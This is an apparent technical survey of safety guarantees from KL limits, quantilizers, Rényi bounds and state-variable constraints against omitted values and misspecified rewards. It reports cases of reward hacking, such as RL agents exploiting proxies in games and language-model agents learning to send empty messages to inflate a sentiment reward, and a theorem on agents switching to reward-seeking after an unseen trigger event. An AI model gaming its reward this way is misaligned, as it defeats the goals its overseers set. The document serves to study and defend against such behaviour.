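A trajectory is the full record of a run's states and actions. A policy and an environment together give each possible trajectory a probability. Suppose the KL divergence of the new policy's trajectory distribution from the baseline's is at most ε. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, the same bound applies to the distributions of anything computed from a trajectory, such as the number of vases broken in a run. This is because a function can only group trajectories together, and grouping can reduce the divergence but not increase it. The bound holds without anyone naming the function in advance, so it passes the test for omitted values.

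Take the event that the vase breaks at some point during a run. If its probability is q under the baseline and p under the new policy, sorting the trajectories into "broken" and "whole" gives

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ ε

With q = 0.001 and a budget of ε = 0.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), p can be at most about 0.0375. The vase could break about 37 times as often as under the baseline policy, but it would still survive more than 96% of runs.

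The cap falls slowly as events get rarer. With the same budget, the probability of an event can still rise from a baseline of one in a million to about 0.012, or 12,000 times its baseline. A budget of ln(1/q) can make an event of baseline probability q certain, so 6.9 nats would let the new policy break the vase on every run.

Similar limits hold for averages. If an omitted value V lies between 0 and 1, then by Pinsker's inequality its average is within √(ε/2) of the baseline's, where ε is the KL budget. For a budget of 0.1 nats, that is about 0.22. For rewards with no fixed range, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that the possible gain grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence if extreme rewards are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The same argument limits losses.

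These are worst cases over every policy within the budget, whereas an optimizer picks one policy in particular. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β is the baseline with each output x reweighted by its proxy reward:

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(R̃(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the baseline goes straight ahead, through the vase, with probability 0.1, and that going straight earns 1 while going around earns 0.8. With β = 1, the probability of going straight rises only to 0.12. With β = 0.1 it rises to 0.45, and with β = 0.05 to 0.86.

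Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived what this reweighting does to any other quantity V:

change in the average of V = Cov( V, exp(R̃/β)/Z )

The covariance is over outputs of the baseline policy. A value's average stays the same if the value is unrelated to the proxy reward in the baseline's behavior, and falls if the value tends to be low where the proxy reward is high. In the example, the chance that the vase survives falls from 0.9 to 0.55 at β = 0.1. Anyone can use samples from the baseline to estimate how a value's average will change before training, but only for values they have thought of.

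Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a proxy grows exponentially with the error in the proxy and with 1/β. Averaging several reward models narrows the gap if their errors cancel, but not if the models share the same errors. A value that all the models leave out is a shared error, so averaging doesn't protect the vase if none of the models accounts for it.

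Other theorems about imperfect rewards assume that the errors are small everywhere. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives performance guarantees that weaken as the best available reward model's largest error in any situation grows. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1. If an intact vase is worth as much as the task itself, omitting the vase from the reward model produces an error as large as the whole range of rewards, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

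*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a more encouraging result. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that proxy. It also considers an agent with a KL penalty for departing from policies chosen without any information about the true reward. However little of that information people supply, some proxy lets this agent outperform those policies if the penalty is strong enough. The result doesn't show how to find that proxy or how strong the penalty should be.

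### Capping every probability ratio

KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay within a KL budget while making a few rare events far more likely. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a workshop paper for a 2016 conference, prevents such large increases. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

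A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, for example the actions people take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. With q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that the base distribution contains. A 0.1-quantilizer drops the bottom 90% and makes everything in the top 10% ten times as likely. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states formally that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

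An event with baseline probability 0.001 has a probability of at most 0.01 under a 0.1-quantilizer. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the baseline is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Under a policy known only to have that same KL divergence, the event could have a probability of up to 0.43.

Best-of-N sampling, a common way of using language models, has the same property. The model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A harmful answer can be picked only if it is among the N, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods on a safety task and a summarization task, and found that best-of-N came close to the highest reward possible for its KL divergence, while three popular training algorithms fell well short. So on those tasks, capping every ratio reduced reward only slightly compared with capping KL divergence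 alone.

Carey splits the true reward into an explicit part U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit part I, which is unknown. Suppose I is never positive, so that everything left out is a possible cost, and suppose the baseline's average hidden cost is at most k. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most k/q, and

E[U + I] ≥ E[U] − k/q

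where both averages are over the quantilizer's actions. If the baseline breaks a $100 vase on one run in a thousand, its hidden cost averages 10 cents, and a 0.1-quantilizer's averages at most a dollar. Taylor also proved that, in this setting, no other strategy with the same cap has a better worst-case guarantee. A strategy that takes any action the baseline never takes has no guarantee at all, because that action's hidden cost could be anything.

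The assumption that I is never positive is essential. Suppose half of the baseline's actions each do 100 units of unrecorded good and the other half each do 100 units of unrecorded harm. These effects average zero under the baseline. But if the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only harmful actions and loses 100 each time. Carey proved that if hidden values can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of the baseline has any guarantee. If the hidden value can't exceed some ceiling c, the quantilizer still has a guarantee, but its worst-case loss grows by c(1 − q)/q, which is 9c for q = 0.1.

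Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately poor proxy rewards. In one, the goal was to drive a car over a hill, and the proxy measured how far right the car was. In another, the goal was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, and the proxy measured how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The games had 901, 3,835 and 380 human demonstrations, respectively. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three games and got a lower true reward than the quantilizers.

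The comparison with plain imitation was less favorable. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two games. Of the three games, the theorem applies only to pinball, because the hidden value there can only be a cost. Carey notes that neural networks trained on samples only approximate the quantilizer in the theorem, so the experiments show how useful the method is in practice more than whether the bound is right.

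Spreading choices out also helps when the reward signal is faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers environments in which some states display a high reward but have a true reward of zero. A maximizer may settle in one of these states. The paper's quantilizing agent instead spreads its time over all the states whose displayed reward is at least δ. If δ is 0.9 and 5 out of 100 of those states are corrupt, the agent's long-run average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

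### Small changes at every step

The caps above apply to whole runs, or to problems with a single choice. If an agent quantilizes separately at every step, the caps multiply. With q = 0.5 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to problems with many steps and gives an algorithm that computes the policy efficiently, but it assumes that hidden costs are independent of each other.

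KL limits have the same difficulty. Suppose the robot works next to the vase all day. At each step, the baseline policy knocks it over with probability 0.0001 and the new policy with probability 0.01. The KL divergence per step is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats

which looks small. But after 100 steps, the vase has broken with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, compared with 1% under the baseline.

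The data-processing inequality still holds here, but it has to be applied to the divergence between whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel when we divide one policy's product by the other's. The logarithm of what remains is a sum over steps, so the trajectory divergence is the sum of the per-step divergences, averaged over the states the new policy visits. Here that is 100 × 0.036, or 3.6 nats. A budget of 3.6 nats guarantees only that the vase breaks on at most 87% of runs. If the budget for all 100 steps together were 0.036 nats, the limit would be under 5%.

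One can work out how quickly a per-step limit loses its force for any omitted reward V between 0 and 1. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action choices in any state. Now run the two policies side by side from the same starting state. In each state, one can link their random choices so that they take the same action with probability at least 1 − α, and let chance treat them identically for as long as they do. The two runs are then still identical after step t, counting from step 0, with probability at least (1 − α)^(t+1). While they are identical they earn the same V, and afterwards they differ by at most 1 per step. With the usual discounting, the two returns therefore differ by at most

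(1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · [ 1 − (1 − α)^(t+1) ] = α / (1 − γ(1 − α))

For α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.50, so a policy that differs from the baseline on one choice in a hundred can lose about half of what V measures.

| Largest change per step, α | Possible loss, γ = 0.9 | Possible loss, γ = 0.99 | Possible loss, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
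| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

This bound is tight, because a simple case reaches it. If the baseline never breaks the vase, the new policy breaks it with probability α at every step, and V is 1 while the vase is whole, then the loss is exactly α/(1 − γ(1 − α)). Irreversible harm is the worst case because one different choice affects every later step. If someone replaced the vase after every step, the loss would be only α.

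Like the bound behind trust regions, this one gets worse as γ approaches 1, but it applies to rewards that the agent can't estimate. *OSIL* (2026), a method for learning safe behavior from recorded runs, bounds its measured reward using the same factor, 1/(1 − γ), and the largest KL divergence in any state. To make the problem tractable, the practical algorithm limits the average divergence instead. That substitution can matter a great deal for an omitted value. If the robot faces the vase in only 1% of the states it visits, an average total variation distance of 0.01 would allow it to change its behavior there completely. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a theorem showing that penalties on action distributions have this kind of weakness.

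### Rewards with heavy tails

A limit on whole trajectories avoids this accumulation, but KL divergence has another weakness involving quantities without an upper bound. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied it in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learned from people's judgments scores a language model's answers, and training penalizes KL divergence from the original model. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error.

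The analysis by Kwa and colleagues depends on how rare extreme values of the proxy reward are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0. Incomes and financial returns are standard examples, while the normal distribution has light tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the baseline, then for any target M and any positive KL budget, however small, some policy stays within the budget and has an average proxy reward above M.

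Their proof constructs such a policy by choosing a large threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. The average score rises by about c or more, because scores above t now occur with probability c/t. The KL divergence from the baseline is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the baseline's probability of scoring above t. Under a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

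Suppose a score above x has baseline probability 1/x³ for x of at least 1, which makes the average 1.5. A policy that scores above 1,000 on 1% of runs has an average of about 16.5 and a KL divergence from the baseline of 0.15 nats. Another policy reaches the same average by scoring above a million once in 100,000 runs, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the baseline had a light tail instead, with probability e^(−x), reaching either of these scores equally often would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

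Kwa and colleagues then extended the result to language models. Their theorem for this case requires that each action lead to a definite next state and that the reward depend only on the final state. Both conditions hold when a model writes an answer token by token and a reward model scores the finished text. They also proved that when a reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in its average. So if the true reward V is light-tailed, the policies they construct have enormous proxy rewards but true rewards no better than the baseline's. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

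For omitted values, this outcome is less alarming than its name. The KL divergence of these policies goes to zero, so every bounded value stays at the baseline's level, and training achieves nothing but also doesn't harm the vase. The danger is in omitted values that are heavy-tailed, because the theorem applies to harms as well as rewards. If losses from a stock-trading agent's mistakes followed the 1/x³ pattern, a policy could multiply the expected loss by 11 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats from the baseline. Optimization would favor such a policy only if the large losses came with a higher proxy reward.

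Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error and the true reward V are light-tailed and independent of each other, and V has no upper limit, then the average of V grows without bound as the KL penalty gets weaker. Independence is a strong condition, and requiring only that the error average zero at every level of V is not enough. In their counterexample, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, but is exactly zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from outputs with middling V and large positive errors, so selecting for high scores leaves the average of V at zero.

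To see which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed and therefore light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. If the chat model produced the best of these 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, and its policy would diverge from the original by 13.35 nats. Favoring the highest-scoring ordinary answers would raise the average reward far more for the same divergence.

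This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in the models they tested, though they could search only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also stress that the theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. A reward with an upper limit rules them out, but clipping the reward can cause other errors. If a trading agent's reward also has a floor, a large loss and a ruinous one can earn the same reward, which leaves the agent no incentive to avoid the ruinous one.

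Earlier experiments found that optimizing a reward model for too long lowers the true reward, which wouldn't happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because the errors aren't independent. They conclude that the KL penalty can't explain RLHF's success by itself. They add that penalizing KL divergence between occupancy measures, instead of action choices, has the same weakness.

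In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures whose order sets how severely they penalize large probability ratios. Order 1 is KL divergence. Order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. As the order goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer caps. The table shows how far the probability of a rare event can rise under each order when the divergence between trajectory distributions is at most 0.1.

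| Baseline probability | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 | Rényi divergence of infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 0.0003 | 0.0000011 |

Zhang and colleagues proved that any fixed limit on Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, whose tails shrink like e^(−x^θ) with θ between 0 and 1. The proof applies to any quantity with such tails, including values omitted from the reward. However, the bound doesn't shrink to zero as the divergence does, so it rules out unlimited harm but doesn't guarantee that a small divergence means little harm. The proof also doesn't cover heavier tails such as 1/x³.

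The best policy under a Rényi limit also differs from the best policy under KL regularization. KL regularization multiplies each output's baseline probability by an exponential of its reward, which strongly favors extreme scores. At order 2, the multiplier is proportional to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, and outputs below the threshold get zero probability. Zhang and colleagues trained language models on rewards that they had made heavy-tailed, and on rewards that adversarial token sequences could inflate. In both cases, Rényi limits of higher order reduced the inflation and kept the proxy closer to the reference reward than KL divergence did. They added the heavy tails because common open reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiments don't show how often the problem arises in normal training.

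*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) changes the reward instead of the limit, using a pessimistic reward model to avoid overrating answers unlike those in its training data. Adding a KL penalty made policies trained on an ordinary reward model much better but made those trained on the pessimistic model worse. This supports the view that the penalty mainly compensates for errors in the learned reward. But dropping the penalty also removes the protection it gave to values that the reward model's training data didn't cover.

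### A learned copy of a trusted policy

All the guarantees so far are about closeness to the baseline policy. For a language model, the policy people trust is human writing, and the baseline is a model trained to predict that writing. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to the predictor does not guarantee that an agent stays close to the people being predicted.

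The problem starts with the direction in which the KL divergence is measured. Training a predictor makes KL(trusted, copy) small, so the copy assigns a reasonable probability to whatever the trusted policy does. This divergence rises very little if the copy also assigns a small probability to things the trusted policy would never do. Suppose a trusted person never walks into the vase, but the copy gives this a 1% chance because the record is too short to rule it out. That adds only 0.01 nats to KL(trusted, copy). A new policy identical to the copy has zero divergence from the copy but infinite divergence from the person. If the new policy is allowed a divergence of about 4.6 nats from the copy, it can walk into the vase every time, since ln 100 is about 4.6.

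Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the trusted actions. It gives shorter programs more weight at the start, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and then updates on the evidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take an event E that has never happened, such as an unusual message appearing on a screen.
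2. For every program that predicts the trusted actions well, there is a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the proxy reward as effectively as it can.
3. The second program is longer only by the code needed to describe E, the proxy reward, a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and a short search procedure. Call this extra length Δ bits. Its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first program's.
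4. Since E has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, and no amount of past data can change the ratio of their weights.
5. When E does happen, the predictor therefore gives at least about that share of its probability to reward-seeking behavior. An agent can adopt this behavior from then on for a one-time KL cost that depends on Δ and not on how long it keeps going.

If the share is one in a million, the total divergence from the baseline is about 14 nats over the rest of the agent's lifetime, even if the people in the record would never act that way. More training data helps only by using up the simple events that have not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions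 despite enormous datasets.

Using total variation distance instead of KL divergence would make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues showed that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy reward, even when the baseline is the trusted policy itself. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the baseline gives zero probability.

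No real system is an ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. One copy of the model played a student in a conversation, and the agent played the teacher. A separate model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The agent's baseline was also Mixtral, and the agent was built so that it could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to get much reward.

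The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tends to draw an empty reply from the student, and the rating model scores an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The agents used most of their budget early in the conversation to establish this silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. The agents with 20 nats also used some of their budget to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and therefore more reward.

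GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts without access to the reward, and rated the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agents' in 89%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the divergence per token.

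A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to turn something that happens in about one in 22,000 conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student's remarks with repeated silence. If they are right, the agents moved further from human behavior than from the model of it. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behavior that a predictor has not ruled out while using little of its budget. It doesn't confirm that the highest-reward behavior is generally simple, which the theorem also requires, and a teacher's silence is far less serious than the loss of control that worries Cohen and colleagues.

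Their proposed remedy is a more cautious copy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give going straight, left and right around the vase these probabilities:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
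| Right | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The last column adds up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the probability that the copy asks a person for help. With suitable settings, the set includes the true model of the trusted policy with high probability. When it does, the copy never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the copy is then within the same budget of the trusted policy, so the data-processing guarantee again applies with the trusted policy as the baseline. Requests for help also become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

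Neither the cautious copy nor the ideal predictor can be computed exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical version of the copy to test. They think a group of separately trained models might approximate the set, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on the group without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. An agent that stays near human behavior may also never reach the best performance available to it.

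### What the guarantee presupposes

Staying close to a baseline policy preserves its faults as well as its virtues. If the baseline breaks the vase on half its runs, a policy with exactly the same trajectories does too. Carey's guarantee makes this explicit through the term k, since a 0.1-quantilizer can incur ten times the baseline's hidden cost.

Both policies also have to act in the same environment, because the transition probabilities cancel only if they are the same for both. If people approved of a routine in an empty room, their approval doesn't carry over once someone has put a vase there.

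Finally, the budget has to cover the whole period over which harm can add up, which may be much longer than one training episode. Suppose a robot crosses rooms with fresh vases 1,000 times, and the baseline breaks a vase on one crossing in a thousand. A budget of 0.1 nats per crossing would let the expected number of broken vases rise from 1 to about 37. A budget of 0.1 nats in total would limit it to about 1.5, but would also leave the robot very little room to improve on the baseline.

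## What do limits on world-state variables guarantee?

Unlike a per-step limit on behavior, a state-space limit does not weaken over time. If the vase has to stay within a centimeter of its place at every step, it is as safe on the thousandth crossing as on the first. However, such a limit protects an omitted value only as far as that value depends on the listed variables. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved the basic result in a model small enough to work through by hand.

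### A world with limited resources

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes. People value all of them, so true utility U, which serves as the true reward, rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise that proxy as far as possible.

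Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final. This holds for any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it counts.

A high floor may keep the harm small. The condition for unlimited harm, given in Theorem 2, is that for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds and the floor of any one omitted attribute is low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that if the condition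 fails, a robot can fully optimize some incomplete proxy while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

A world with two attributes shows the difference. Let U = 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), with x + y at most 0, and start at x = y = 0, where U is 0. The proxy counts only x. If the robot raises x by 1 and lowers y by 1, U falls to about −1.1. If it raises x by 5 and lowers y by 5, U falls to about −146, because each further unit of x adds less to U and each further unit of y lost reduces U by more. If U were x + y, these trades would leave it unchanged, and the condition in Theorem 2 would fail.

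Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is finite, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers' proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

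Suppose every floor is zero and the system starts with revenue 1, engagement 1, diversity 6 and well-being 7, for a utility of 15. With no limit, the robot raises revenue and engagement to √50 (about 7.07) each and lets the other two fall to zero. The proxy score rises from 2 to 14.1, but true utility falls from 15 to 14.1.

### Freezing what the proxy leaves out

Suppose the robot has to leave diversity at 6 and well-being at 7. Their squares use 85 of the 100 units, so revenue and engagement share the remaining 15 and reach √7.5, or about 2.74 each. Utility rises to 18.5.

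Proposition 2 generalizes this. Write a state as (s_J, s_K), where s_J contains the attributes in the proxy and s_K the rest, and let s_K⁰ be the starting values of the rest. Let the proxy be the true utility with the unmentioned attributes held at those values:

Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁰)

If the robot never changes the unmentioned attributes, then s_K = s_K⁰ in every state it reaches, and U(s) = U(s_J, s_K⁰) = Ũ(s_J). So every gain in the proxy Ũ is an equal gain in the true utility U. In the recommender example, the designers' proxy differs from Ũ only by a constant, 13, which doesn't affect what the robot does.

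Freezing variables protects more than U, because any function of the frozen variables keeps its starting value, whether or not anyone has thought of it. If the robot must leave every object in a room where it was, it also preserves the order of a family's photographs, even if nobody mentioned that order. The guarantee therefore passes the test for omitted values when those values depend only on the frozen variables.

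### Allowing some movement

Freezing is often too strict, since most useful work moves something. Suppose each protected variable k can move by at most δₖ from its reference value. Let Lₖ be its sensitivity, meaning the most that true utility can change per unit of k anywhere in the allowed range. Moving the protected variables one at a time from their reference values to their actual values changes utility by at most Lₖδₖ for each, so

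U(s) ≥ Ũ(s_J) − Σ Lₖδₖ

and the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus this sum. In the recommender example, every sensitivity is 1, so a tolerance of one unit on both diversity and well-being can cost at most 2. The robot uses all of it, lowering them to 5 and 6 and raising revenue and engagement to about 4.42 each. The proxy gains 6.8, so utility has to gain at least 4.8, and it gains exactly that, reaching 19.8. This is better than freezing because the starting state was unbalanced. The best possible state has all four attributes at 5, for a utility of 20.

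| Tolerance on diversity and on well-being | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| 7 (no limit in practice) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score keeps rising as the tolerance grows, so the designer can't use it to decide where to stop. Choosing a tolerance requires a rough idea of the sensitivities, which can grow as the variables change. In the two-attribute world above, the sensitivity of y is 1 at the start but 2.72 after y has fallen by 1. Small losses also add up, so a thousand protected variables that can each cause a loss of 0.01 can together cause a loss of 10.

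The same bound holds for an omitted value V, with V's sensitivities in place of U's. The designer can't estimate these sensitivities for a value nobody has thought of, and so knows that the loss is limited but not how large it could be. The designer can calculate the limit without knowing the sensitivities only if the tolerance is zero.

### What the proof requires

A limit on a world-state variable works only if someone lists the variable, the system can measure it, and the robot can keep it within the limit. If the list contains diversity but not well-being, the robot reduces well-being from 7 to 0. Total utility in the example still rises to 17.3 because gains in the other attributes outweigh the loss, but in a world that meets the condition of Theorem 2, they need not.

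A limit applies to the measured value of a variable. If well-being is measured by a user survey, the limit holds the survey score steady, and the robot could do that by changing who answers the survey. The robot also lacks full control over well-being, because other people and events affect it. If they cause it to fall, the robot may be unable to obey the limit, or may have to interfere with other people to do so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

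The proxy also has to represent the trade-offs between its attributes correctly. Cross and colleagues examined proxies that include every attribute but get these trade-offs wrong, a case Neth had raised in a review of the earlier theorems. Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the attributes are bounded, some proxy of this kind drives utility to η or below if and only if some state on the frontier has a utility of at most η.

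In the recommender example, one state on the frontier has revenue at 10 and the other three attributes at zero, for a utility of 10. A proxy that counts all four attributes but gives revenue 100 times its proper weight leads to a utility of about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 that results from leaving two attributes out. Including everything people care about is therefore not enough if the weights are badly wrong.

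Freezing diversity and well-being limits this damage too. The worst state on the remaining frontier has a utility of 16.9, still above the starting level. This isn't guaranteed in general, because if revenue and engagement had already been well balanced, a badly weighted proxy could have lowered utility.

Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent trained to pursue both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that rises with both still leads the agent to serve as many meals as possible while leaving customers with no satisfaction. The researchers stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Driving utility to its lowest possible level also requires an unusual set of possible states.

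Frozen attributes can't improve either, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine freezing with regular human corrections. In each round, a person picks the attribute that adds the most utility per unit of resource and the one that adds the least. The robot trades off these two and keeps the rest fixed. If utility has diminishing returns and the resource constraint is convex, the process converges to the best possible state. In the example, utility rises from 15 to 18.2, 19.8, 19.9 and 20. However, the person has to know what every attribute is worth in every round, so the method can't handle attributes that nobody has thought of.

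### Asking before changing anything

A robot can help with the list by asking the user about possible changes. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide the features of the robot's surroundings into free features, which the robot may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features, which the user hasn't mentioned. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

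To find its plan, the robot solves the linear program for constrained decision processes with one added condition:

μ(s, a) = 0 for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value

This is a CMDP whose limit on side effects is zero. If the robot's model of the world is correct, no locked or unknown feature ever changes. This limit may make the plan slow or leave no possible plan.

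In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some of those also require moving a box that might contain something fragile. Asking the user about every feature would be tedious, so the algorithm first drops any feature that no optimal plan would change, whatever they answer. This removes one door and one box, leaving the carpet, another door and two other boxes.

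If the robot can ask about only a few features, it chooses them by minimax regret. A question's regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different one. The robot works out the largest regret each question could have, given the possible answers, and picks the question for which this is smallest.

Suppose a route that changes nothing takes 10 steps, crossing the carpet takes 4 and going through the door takes 6, and the robot can ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free. It then takes 10 steps, 4 more than if it had asked about the door. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet is free, and it takes 6 more steps than if it had asked about the carpet. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

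Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. It always found a question with the smallest possible worst-case regret, and it was faster than checking every combination. A simpler greedy rule often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but it did worse as the choice got harder. A poor choice of question can't make the robot unsafe, because safety depends only on the plan it carries out. Their follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers cases where the robot starts without a known safe plan. The method there aims to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

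The robot asks about the carpet even if the user never thought about it, so users don't need to anticipate every harm. But the robot can ask only about features in its model. If the model has no feature for scratches on the floor, the robot won't ask about them or avoid them.

### Penalties that need no list

Some impact penalties do without a list of protected features. They measure how much the agent changes what it could do next, on the idea that harmful changes tend to close off options. Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability. If N is the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y, then

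R(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γ^N ]

This is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the reference state:

d(s; ref) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(ref; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

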